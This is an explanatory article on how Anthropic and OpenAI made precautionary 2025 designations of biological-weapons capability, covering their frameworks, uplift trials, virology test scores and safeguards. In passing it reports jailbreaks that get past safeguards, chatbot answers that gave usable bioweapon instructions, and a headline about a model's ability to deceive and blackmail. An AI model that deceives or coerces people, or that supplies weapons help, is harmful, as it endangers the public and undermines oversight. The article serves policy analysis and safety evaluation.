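# AI developers' precautionary designations of dangerous biological capability as policy evidence

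## Two companies' announcements in 2025 and the terms needed to read them

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone kill large numbers of people. The ability to help make biological weapons is among those they watch most closely. Some have published rules that define levels of dangerous ability and require stronger protections at higher levels. A designation is a company's formal decision to treat a model as having reached one of these levels. It is precautionary if the company makes it because it could not rule the ability out, without having shown that the model has it.

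In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, each made their first precautionary designation about biological weapons. Lawmakers, officials and skeptics have argued since then about what such decisions show.

### The two announcements

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, which it had not applied to any earlier model. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that it had "not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 capabilities actually require" those protections. It added that its rules allowed it to "err on the side of caution", and that it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that the model was below the level of concern.

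A longer document from the same month, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), gives two explanations for the decision. The first is that, after releasing its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company resolved to put its next most advanced model under the stricter protections even if it had not yet found them necessary, partly to get practice in running them. The second is that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, and the company "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3. Both explanations may be true, but the test results are stronger evidence about Opus 4, because the company made its plan before anyone had finished testing the model. Anthropic also judged that Claude Sonnet 4, which it announced on the same day, did not approach the level of concern, so the company was not simply applying ASL-3 to every new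 model.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky" (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). The company felt only that the model was close enough to the threshold that it could not rule out the risk.

ASL-3 has two sets of safeguards, one against misuse and one against theft of the model. To limit misuse, Anthropic runs separate AI models, called classifiers, that scan users' messages and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also pays outside researchers who find universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards. To guard against theft, the company uses more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems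 that hold the model. Anthropic designed these controls mainly against criminals and other attackers who do not work for a state.

OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can research a question over many steps, operate a web browser, run code and draw on a user's files. OpenAI said it had decided to treat the launch as "High capability in the Biological and Chemical domain" and activate the safeguards for that level. It said it did "not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" create severe biological harm, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

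The two companies hedged in slightly different ways. Anthropic said it had not finished its evaluation, while OpenAI said its evidence was not definitive, which leaves open how much evidence it had.

Some press reports dropped the hedge. The headline of Nolan's Fortune article, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025), attributes to OpenAI a warning it had not given. The article quotes the precautionary wording. It also quotes Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, who called the risk "very real" and conceded in the same series of posts that "we can't say for sure" that the model could enable a novice. But near the top, the article states without qualification that the model can give novices meaningful assistance. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) uses "raises" in the headline but "might raise"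 in the text.

The press treated Anthropic's announcement similarly. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) explained Level 3 as "meaning it poses 'significantly higher risk'" but omitted that Anthropic was unsure whether the model belonged at that level. The trade site The Decoder reported this uncertainty. Readers' understanding of Anthropic's claim therefore depended a good deal on which outlet they read.

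### The vocabulary of the announcements

Each company made its decision under a safety framework, a developer's published statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which protections each level of capability requires. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Both companies wrote their frameworks voluntarily. As Perrigo pointed out in May 2025, Anthropic could change its policy at will, judged its own compliance, and risked only its reputation if it broke the rules.

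In a framework, a capability threshold is the level of ability at which stronger protections become mandatory. Both thresholds at issue in 2025 concern giving substantial help to people with little training, though the companies word them differently.

The labels are easy to misread. "High" is OpenAI's name for a level of capability. OpenAI activated its safeguards by treating the launch as High, which is different from finding that the model had reached that level. ASL-3 is the name of a set of protections. Anthropic can apply them without having concluded that a model crossed the threshold, and did so with Opus 4. Axios was therefore wrong to describe ASL-3 as a rating on a four-point scale of risk, since the label refers to the safeguards rather than the model.

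A system card is a document that developers publish alongside a model to report their tests and describe the model's risks and safeguards. The developer writes the card, but it may include outside testers' findings. The card for Opus 4 ran to 120 pages and included such findings.

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Frameworks often name the four together, but most of the worry about chatbots concerns biology. In posts that Nolan quotes, Barak explained that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear or radiological ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. Another reason is the possible death toll. Kaplan told Perrigo that most things a terrorist could do might kill ten or a hundred people, whereas COVID had killed millions.

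Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources, usually the internet alone. In the trials that Kaplan described to Perrigo, Anthropic compared novices who used a version of Claude without the new safeguards against novices who had search engines or older models, and biosecurity experts graded the results. The size of any uplift depends on the comparison, so the same model will look more dangerous when compared with a search engine than with last year's chatbot. Companies sometimes use the word differently. The chapter on hacking in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses it to mean how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it. An uplift trial measures how well people perform a task under supervision and does not show whether any gain would lead to real harm.

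"Novice" is used loosely. Anthropic means someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Kaplan's example of a "novice terrorist" was Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 and had no science degree. The term generally means a person with at most basic scientific training and no specialist laboratory experience, but each framework and trial defines it differently, and a result for biology graduates may not hold for someone like McVeigh.

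Novices lack, above all, tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people find hard to write down and usually learn by doing. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a February 2026 article in Transformer, gives the examples of pipetting exactly 50 microliters of liquid without contaminating it and working out why a PCR reaction (a standard way of copying DNA) has failed. Textbooks alone will not teach a novice to do either. For a long time this was the main reason to doubt that a chatbot could help much. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risk, suggests that some of this knowledge may be less tacit than people assume. On his account, it consists of many scattered facts that a human can connect only through years of experience but a language model can hold all at once. If he is right, a model could convey some of this knowledge in text, though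 a novice would still need manual skills such as steady pipetting.

### Why there is so little else to go on

Nobody has publicly documented an AI-assisted biological attack. Biological attacks of any kind are rare, so there is hardly any record of harm from which to measure a change.

Biological attacks are rare, but sources differ on how many there have been. *From pandemics to preparedness*, a review article, gives 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* relies on a 2015 risk assessment that lists 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, plus 24 "biocrimes" between 1990 and 2015. Of the 42 incidents, only the anthrax letters mailed in the United States in 2001 killed anyone, and they killed five people. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* lists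 123 events involving biological agents between 1990 and 2020. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple dozen attacks in history. The counts probably differ largely because they cover different periods and some include hoaxes and threats. The number of deaths is small in all of them.

Analysts cannot detect a trend quickly from numbers this low. If incidents occur independently at an average of one a year, roughly the rate in the 2015 assessment, about a quarter of all years will see two or more by chance alone (1 − 2/e ≈ 0.26). A year with double the usual number would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether AI had made attacks easier. A trend in deadly attacks, with one in four decades, would take far longer to detect. Batalis contrasts this with hacking, where analysts can study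 a huge number of successful and failed attempts.

The record also doesn't show why attacks are so rare. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, and almost none of the recipients attack anyone. David Manheim, who runs a research group on long-term risks, infers that most people do not want to commit terrorism. If attacks are rare because few people want to commit them, spreading knowledge more widely may change little. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears instead that many malicious people of ordinary ability lack only the skill, and that AI could supply it. The small number of past attacks is consistent with both views, so lawmakers cannot use it to judge how much to worry about a chatbot that explains virology well.

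There is some evidence that people have asked chatbots about biological weapons. According to *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*, a Herald Business summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, experts who reviewed ChatGPT conversations found that some answers on the subject were accurate and simple enough for a person with high-school biology to follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts and did not report them to American law enforcement. Nobody has shown that a user went on to produce anything, and following written instructions is different from getting a laboratory procedure to work.

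In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which researchers, several with links to state institutions, had used Claude for biology that could serve either medicine or weapons. The headline of CBS News' report, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026), was more alarming than Anthropic's own conclusion. The company took the cases as evidence of a pattern of state-linked researchers evading its access controls, "not of the imminence of biological threats". In one case, a project on avian influenza, the researcher had used only weaker Claude models, and Anthropic judged that the models' help had been mainly clerical. Because the users were working scientists, the cases provide little evidence of what novices could do, which was the concern of the 2025 designations.

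People debating policy rely on developers' own statements largely because they have nothing better. A developer can test its model with the safeguards off and see how customers use it. Anthropic claims that providers gain "threat-relevant visibility into real-world use" that even governments lack. An official who wants to know whether the newest model could help a terrorist can turn to few outsiders with comparable access. But the developer also sells the model, chose the threshold, ran or commissioned the tests, and wrote the announcement.

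### Three ways to read a designation

A designation can be read as evidence of danger. On this reading, the people who know the model best looked for a reason to think it safe without further protection and didn't find one, so others should worry more.

Such an announcement can also be read as marketing. Saying that a product may be powerful enough to help build a weapon advertises its power, and the accompanying safeguards make the seller look responsible to customers and regulators.

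The designations may also be nothing more than caution. A company that expects its models to keep improving may prefer to add protections early, in which case the date of the designation depends more on the company's tolerance for risk than on any particular fact about the model.

These readings can all be true of the same decision. A company might see a real rise in its test scores, adopt stronger protections because a false alarm would do less harm than a missed danger, and welcome the publicity.

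## How failing to rule out a danger leads to a designation

Both companies made their 2025 designations under recently revised rules. Anthropic's new version took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI's dates from 15 April, three months before the release of ChatGPT agent. Anthropic's rules committed it to treating a model as over the threshold unless the company could show otherwise, whereas OpenAI's left doubtful cases to its managers' judgment.

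### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines the threshold at issue, CBRN-3, as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons". An appendix to the policy instead refers to help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" such weapons. Because the appendix uses "or" rather than "and", a model that gave a novice substantial help with producing a pathogen, but none with spreading it, would meet the appendix's definition and arguably not the first.

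Anthropic measures a model's help against what the same people could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumes they start without specialist expertise but have funding and up to a year to work. Because the date is fixed, better search engines and rival chatbots do not raise the baseline. Anthropic chose this baseline to measure how much risk the current generation of models has added, but it acknowledges that the comparison is hard in practice and that it is "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". Its staff work from a confidential list of worrying capabilities, which the company planned to share with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Outsiders can read the definition of CBRN-3, but they cannot check a model against the list.

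Anthropic first checks whether a new model is "notably more capable" than the last one it tested in full. A model qualifies if automated tests suggest a gain equal to a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. It also qualifies if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques have accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, can also order full testing in other cases.

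In full testing, staff first map the most likely ways someone could misuse the model. They then test a version without its usual training to refuse harmful requests, since an attacker might get around that training or steal the model. They must give it the tools and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could obtain, and forecast how far it might improve before the next round of tests. The results must provide "strong evidence that the model does not have the requisite skills", so the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to release the model under ASL-2, Anthropic's ordinary protections.

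Staff set out their case in a Capability Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it succeeds. Before a release, they share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Under the policy, neither body votes on the individual decision.

If the two officers agree that the model is "sufficiently far below" the threshold, ASL-2 stays in place. If staff cannot show this, Anthropic must "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It must then apply ASL-3, notify a US government body, and check that the model has not reached CBRN-4, the level at which it could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons program and would need still stronger protections.

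Anthropic expected this rule to apply to models that might turn out to be harmless. In a footnote to the policy, the company warns of "a substantial period" in which models are "not demonstrably close" to the threshold but it still cannot rule out the risk to its own satisfaction.

The rule dates from October 2024, before Anthropic had Opus 4's results. Under its original 2023 policy, the company relied on tests chosen in advance, with a sixfold safety buffer between a model and the threshold. It gave up the fixed tests because they could miss new risks or prove too strict. It also dropped the buffer, arguing that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large one should be. As a result, the policy does not define "sufficiently far" numerically, and two people can disagree about whether the same scores meet that standard.

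### OpenAI's procedure

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has High capability in biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. A novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Counterfactual assistance is help beyond what novices would have had anyway, and OpenAI's baseline for this is unlimited access to the tools of 2021. That baseline predates ChatGPT and is two years earlier than Anthropic's, so the same model could show more uplift by OpenAI's measure.

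A model reaches the next level, Critical, if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the most serious class listed by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It also reaches Critical if, once connected to suitable tools, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat "without human intervention".

OpenAI may release and sell a model designated High once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model is designated Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

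OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold. It can follow the tests with "deep dives", such as probing by experts, assessments by outside organizations or wet-lab studies. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and also uses their results as indicators for chemistry, so the word "chemical" in ChatGPT agent's designation does not mean that OpenAI had comparable evidence about chemical weapons.

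The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The committee can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more research. OpenAI describes the finding as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a test score alone does not decide it. The committee only makes recommendations. The chief executive or their appointee makes the final decision and can act without the committee, which in OpenAI's words cannot "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership chooses the committee's members. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

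OpenAI's framework has no counterpart to Anthropic's rule for doubtful cases. OpenAI regards any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do. It also promises to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even before a formal finding. But neither commitment obliges it to treat a model as High when the model's capability is uncertain. The framework allowed OpenAI's precautionary designation in July 2025 but did not require it.

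### Why ruling out produces false alarms

A rule-out test is one that a model with the dangerous capability would have to pass. Suppose testers give a model written questions about why a virology experiment went wrong. If the model cannot answer them, it is unlikely to be able to coach a novice through the same experiment, so failure is reassuring. Answering them all shows only that the model knows the answers. A novice it coached might still misunderstand the advice, contaminate the sample or give up.

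Passing a rule-in test would be strong evidence that a model has the capability. The clearest example would be a wet-lab trial in which novices with the model completed the relevant work and novices without it did not. Such trials are slow and expensive, and testing whether people can make an actual weapon would be unethical, so testers have to use harmless substitutes. Companies that release models every few months mostly rely on rule-out tests. Anthropic used the term "rule-out evaluations" in its August 2025 report on Claude Opus 4.1, when it was already applying them to the next level up, ASL-4.

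A company that clears models only when it can rule out danger will sometimes designate models that are below the threshold. Suppose, as a simplification, that the company can measure a model's ability as a single number, with a random error that follows a bell curve, and that it wants at most a 5% chance of clearing a model exactly at the threshold. It must then clear only models that score at least 1.645 standard deviations of the error below the threshold. A model whose true ability is exactly that far below the threshold has a 50% chance of being designated, and one only just below the threshold has a chance of about 95%. If models improve in small steps, several in a row may fall within this margin.

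More accurate tests would narrow the margin but could not remove it. If the company instead waited for proof of danger before designating anything, it would release some dangerous models under ordinary protections. The better policy depends on how much worse a missed danger is than an unnecessary safeguard. When the possible harm is a pandemic and the safeguard is a filter that sometimes blocks a legitimate question, a fairly high rate of false alarms is easy to defend.

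Real tests add another source of false alarms, because answering questions is easier than helping someone succeed in a laboratory. Models will probably pass the written tests some time before they become dangerous. Once a model passes, the company can no longer rule the danger out, even if it has learned little about whether the danger exists. A company might also make the same designation because it ran out of time to test. An outsider cannot tell from "we could not rule it out" whether the model is worrying or the test was inadequate, so the reasons behind each decision matter more than the label.

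### One clearance and two designations

Anthropic's rule did not make a designation automatic, at least while models were weak enough for tests to show they were below the CBRN-3 threshold. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2 after judging it "sufficiently far below" that threshold. But the company had seen some improvement on proxy tasks for biological weapons work, and it expected later models to be near or over the threshold soon.

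Three months later, the company could not reach the same conclusion about Opus 4. The model scored higher, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it "performed qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested". The online summary *Primers • Claude 4* reports that the model's result in one trial was within the limit Anthropic had set, but that the company thought it too close to the limit to rule out the danger. A safety margin is supposed to work this way, but a company that does not state its margin in advance is free to decide what counts as close.

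Anthropic also said that as models approach a threshold, it takes longer to determine whether they have crossed it. That would explain why it launched Opus 4 without knowing whether the model had done so.

Anthropic's account leaves some doubt about whether it had to apply ASL-3 protections to Opus 4. In its announcement, the company refers to erring on the side of caution, which suggests a voluntary step. But it also describes the stronger protections as a requirement for any model it has not yet determined to be sufficiently far below a threshold. By that description, ASL-3 was compulsory for Opus 4 until testing was complete, and only the earlier plan to use the protections regardless of the test results was voluntary.

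Preparing early also reduced the risk of disruption to Anthropic's releases and training. If the protections had not been ready, the policy would have required temporary substitutes that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or sending certain subjects to a weaker model. If those had not been enough, Anthropic would have had to withdraw the model. It would also have had to pause the training of comparable models until its security met the ASL-3 standard. A company that expected to soon fail a rule-out test therefore had good reason to build the safeguards first, both for safety and to keep its releases on schedule.

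Anthropic can correct a false alarm by removing the protections later, which in principle makes the mistake less serious. But going back to ASL-2 would require the same strong evidence of safety that Anthropic could not produce in the first place.

OpenAI signaled its decision in advance. On 18 June 2025, it wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected "upcoming AI models" to reach High capability in biology. It placed its existing models, including o3, below that level. OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, and that they could not definitively predict misuse. But it considered it unacceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how strong its safeguards should be.

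OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and designated it High 29 days after telling the public to expect a High model. This timing makes the designation harder to interpret. The forecast may have been accurate, but it may also have made a cautious finding easier for managers, because clearing the next model would have required more explanation than designating it.

In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI reported only "an incremental improvement" over its previous models, but it considered those models "already on the cusp" of High capability. It argued that each recent gain might look minor, but enough of them could together carry a model across the threshold. OpenAI followed its Safety Advisory Group's recommendation to treat the release as High.

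This argument addresses a weakness in testing. Suppose a test cannot reliably detect gains of less than ten points, and four successive models each improve by five. Comparing each model only with its predecessor would show no clear change, even though the gains total 20 points. Anthropic's preliminary check guards against this problem by comparing a new model with the last one tested in full, so small gains add up until they trigger another full round of testing.

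The argument is weaker as a reason for designating ChatGPT agent in particular. It shows that a series of small steps can cross a threshold, but not which step crosses it. The same reasoning could have supported designating o3, which OpenAI had just placed below High, or waiting for the model after ChatGPT agent. The case for choosing ChatGPT agent depends almost entirely on whether the earlier models really were "on the cusp", and OpenAI's judgment of that came from the same imperfect tests.

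### What the designations set in motion

Both products went on sale with several layers of protection. To train the classifiers for Opus 4, Anthropic sorted possible uses of Claude into prohibited, clearly acceptable and in between, then generated artificial examples of each. The classifiers are meant to block long chains of assistance with a weapon, not single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. Anthropic expected them to moderately increase the computing needed to run the model and to block some legitimate questions.

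Other systems examine conversations afterwards. They can be more accurate because they do not have to keep up with a live exchange, but they cannot stop an answer before the user sees it. When staff find a new jailbreak, they aim to strengthen the classifiers against it within days or weeks. Vetted organizations can get exemptions from some of the blocking, but Anthropic still monitors their use.

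OpenAI's restrictions covered more of ordinary biology. It trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all help with weapons and to withhold detailed, practical instructions on "dual-use" topics, which have both peaceful and harmful applications. OpenAI recognized that some of the riskiest dual-use material could serve vaccine or drug research. It also designed its safeguards to keep experts from getting help with known biological threats, although the High threshold concerns only novices.

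A fast automated classifier checks all of the agent's traffic, including users' messages, calls to outside tools and final answers. It passes anything related to biology to a slower reasoning model, which decides whether the content is safe to show. OpenAI tuned the system to catch as much dangerous material as possible, even though this meant flagging more harmless requests. On a set of deliberately difficult cases, the reasoning model caught about 84% of the dangerous content, and about 35% of what it flagged was not dangerous. The error rate in everyday use may be quite different, but the figures show how much inconvenience to legitimate users OpenAI was prepared to accept.

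OpenAI can also ban users and, in extreme cases, report them to the police. It tried this process on two days of activity by testers it had hired, and its reviewers banned their accounts. The company was also building a program to give vetted researchers in fields such as biodefense access to a version that answers questions on dual-use topics in detail but still refuses to help with weapons.

Filters are of little use if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, because the thief could run the model without the filters. OpenAI protects its weights with restricted access, limits on outgoing data and monitoring by dedicated security teams. Anthropic employees who need access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expires automatically. Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related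 roles, close to the bottom of the 5–10% it had expected ASL-3 to require. The May revision of its policy removed sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard has to cover.

Much of this work predated the designations. Anthropic had already paid outside researchers to attack its ASL-3 classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that was not required to have them. By June, OpenAI had put early versions of its safeguards on many current models, including o3. The companies would have borne a good part of the cost even if they had ruled out the danger in Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent. The burdens that continued after launch included computing time for the filters, staff to review flagged accounts, and delays for biologists who had to prove who they were before getting a full answer.

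## The tests behind the two 2025 decisions

The harmless substitutes that Anthropic and OpenAI used in 2025 were written plans, exam questions, and computer-based design tasks. Opus 4 did much better than its predecessor on some of them, while ChatGPT agent did about as well as o3 on several of its tests and clearly better on only a few.

### Planning an attack on paper

Anthropic's closest test to its definition of CBRN-3 was a trial of how much Claude helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic put participants in groups of eight to ten and gave them up to two days to write a detailed plan. The control group had only basic internet resources. Other groups also had Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4, with the safeguards removed. Participants could use any software but got no advice on how to use it. Specialists at Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans against a detailed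 rubric covering the main steps.

The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic divided each assisted group's score by the control group's and reported uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had tested in an earlier round, had an uplift of 1.53 times on Deloitte's updated rubric. Every participant made critical errors, with or without Claude. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that plans written with the Claude 4 models contained substantially fewer such errors than the control group's.

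Anthropic had two limits for this trial. Uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and uplift of five times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times, which was below the lower limit but too close to it for Anthropic to clear the model.

The small size of the groups supports that decision. Anthropic reports a margin of plus or minus 13 points for both the control average and the Opus 4 average. The averages are most precise if this margin is the spread among individual participants. Even then, with nine people in each group, the standard error is about 4 points for each average and about 0.5 for the ratio between them, so the true multiple could easily have been 2 or 3. The trial gives good evidence that Opus 4 helped people write better plans, but it could not show whether the multiple was above or below 2.8.

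The multiple also depends heavily on the control group, eight to ten people who used the internet without Claude. If they had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same 63% for Opus 4 would have given an uplift of almost 2.9 times, which is over the limit.

### What a multiple of 25% can mean

The upper limit may have been impossible to reach, as Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an audit for the research group Epoch AI. Five times the 25% baseline would be a score of 125%. If the rubric stops at 100%, no model could have shown more than a fourfold uplift, however dangerous it was.

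Anthropic gave an alternative upper limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but did not define the term. If raw uplift is the difference between the two scores, the assisted group would have needed to score 105%. Ho and Berg suggest that it may instead be the difference divided by the assisted score. By that definition, a raw uplift of 0.8 is the same as a fivefold uplift, which was also unattainable. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that monitors AI companies' safety practices, called the trial's thresholds "absurd" in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025).

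Anthropic's explanation suggests how this came about. The company took its limits from an analysis of real-world risk and adopted a similar threshold for the written trial, although it considered such trials much weaker proxies. A fivefold increase makes sense for the chance that an attack succeeds, which may start at a fraction of a percent, but much less sense for a grade that starts at 25%. The lower limit is usable, since 2.8 times 25% is 70%, and it was the one that mattered because Anthropic was trying to rule the danger out.

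The trial graded plans, and a plan's grade does not measure the chance that the project would succeed. If a project has ten independent steps that must all work, raising the chance of success at each step from 25% to 63% raises the chance that the whole project succeeds from about one in a million to about one in a hundred. That is roughly a 10,000-fold increase, although the same two percentages give an uplift of only 2.5. If one step requires a manual skill that the person lacks, the project's chance of success stays at zero. The trial cannot distinguish between these cases. Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure how measured uplift translates into real uplift, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model.

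The trial had faults, but there were few others like it. In a July 2025 comparison of seven AI developers, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one trial for Anthropic and none for the other six, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI had run one with the older GPT-4.

### Anthropic's other results

Anthropic also ran tests without human participants. These are its main published results for the two Claude 4 models, with the limits it used:

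| Test | Anthropic's limit | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.8 times or less acceptable; 5 times or more a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Under 50% rules out; over 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Under 50% rules out; over 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge questions | As good as experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
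| LAB-Bench (general laboratory biology) | Human level on all four parts | Reached on three | Close on three |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |

The long virology tasks give the strongest evidence against Opus 4. In each, a model with software tools worked through a many-step design problem and wrote laboratory protocols. On one task, Opus 4 scored above the level that Anthropic had said would rule the capability in. By that standard, the result was worse than Anthropic's public statements suggested, since the company had said only that it could not rule the danger out.

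Two facts limit what the 83% shows. Anthropic gave the model five attempts at each task and counted the best, but an attacker might be unable to tell which attempt was best. Anthropic made this point about another of its tests, on creative biology problems, and preferred the average score there. The improvement over earlier models also came mostly from the design part of the tasks, which a model can do entirely on a computer.

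On the 33 knowledge questions, however, Opus 4 beat the experts on 17, one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although Anthropic considered the test unreliable because people graded the answers. Every model Anthropic tried, including Opus 4, also failed to complete a test of whether it could get around DNA suppliers' safety checks.

Deloitte's specialists spent three days questioning the models, with and without safeguards. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. But it did poorly in other key parts and made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. They saw some improvement in Sonnet 4, though not enough to increase harm. Their report deserves weight because Anthropic had asked them directly whether releasing each model without ASL-3 would meaningfully raise the risk, which can't be determined from a test score.

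These results are not fully independent of one another. Deloitte graded the planning trial, questioned the models, wrote the 33 knowledge questions and helped design the long virology tasks. If its staff misjudged which parts of weapons work are hardest, the mistake would have affected all four tests.

Anthropic's decision to clear Sonnet 4 is harder to follow than its decision about Opus 4. Sonnet 4 scored above 50% on both long virology tasks, so neither ruled the danger out, and Anthropic's own scheme called for further evaluation at such scores. Anthropic instead noted that the model scored below the level that would rule the capability *in*. It also cited the planning trial, though that trial used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the final one. Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic kept describing Sonnet 4 as less capable than Opus 4, which does not show that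 it lacked dangerous capabilities. The low uplift and the specialists' report may have been enough to justify clearing it, but Anthropic did not say which results it based the decision on.

All of these tests concern biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by British and American government institutes. For nuclear and radiological risks it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only high-level metrics and guidance with the company.

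### The Virology Capabilities Test

Both companies used questions on practical virology from SecureBio. The best-known set is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio built with the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*, the test has 322 questions about problems that arise in laboratory work, with images as well as text. Virologists with PhD-level training wrote and checked the questions and tried to choose questions that a web search would not answer.

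Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists when compared with each on the questions in that person's field. All but one of the leading models tested beat the expert average.

The experts' average of 22.1% is low in large part because of the test's format. In the version they took, each question has several statements, and a respondent must select every true one and no false ones to get any credit. If each question had five statements and errors were independent, someone who judged 74% of the statements correctly would get about 22% of the questions right, and someone who judged 85% correctly would get about 44%. On these assumptions, o3 judged individual statements only moderately better than the experts, although its score was twice theirs.

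Scores on the test rose quickly. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 through eight sets of biology questions, ten times each. The best score on VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled over that period. Anthropic reports that Claude went from below the expert average to comfortably above it within a year.

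VCT results are good evidence that models have practical knowledge that is hard to look up. But the test's questions contain the relevant details, whereas a beginner in a laboratory must first notice what has gone wrong and describe it accurately.

Anthropic called VCT "saturated" in the Opus 4 system card because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed the expert average. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was only 43.8%. Later models have scored higher, which supports their view. *RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial online summary, gives 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, both released in 2026. But Anthropic was right that VCT was no longer useful for its own decision. It had set its limit at the expert average and had cleared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored above it, so a score above the limit could not show why Opus 4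 needed stronger protections.

### ChatGPT agent's results

OpenAI tested versions of ChatGPT agent that it had trained not to refuse dangerous questions. On several tests, the agent scored no higher than earlier models or scored below human experts.

One test used 108 open-ended questions about laboratory protocols. Each question describes a procedure containing a serious error and what happened when someone followed it, and the model has to explain how to fix the error. OpenAI gave the same questions to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42%, and their consensus answers scored 54%. ChatGPT agent scored higher than OpenAI's other models, but all of them scored below the scientists' median.

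OpenAI had earlier published a score of 43% for o3 on this test, just above the scientists' median. It lowered the score to below the median after further work to remove contamination, which occurs when a model can find answers instead of working them out. Neither score is strong evidence that o3 does better or worse than the median scientist, because with 108 questions, a score near 42% has a standard error of almost 5 points.

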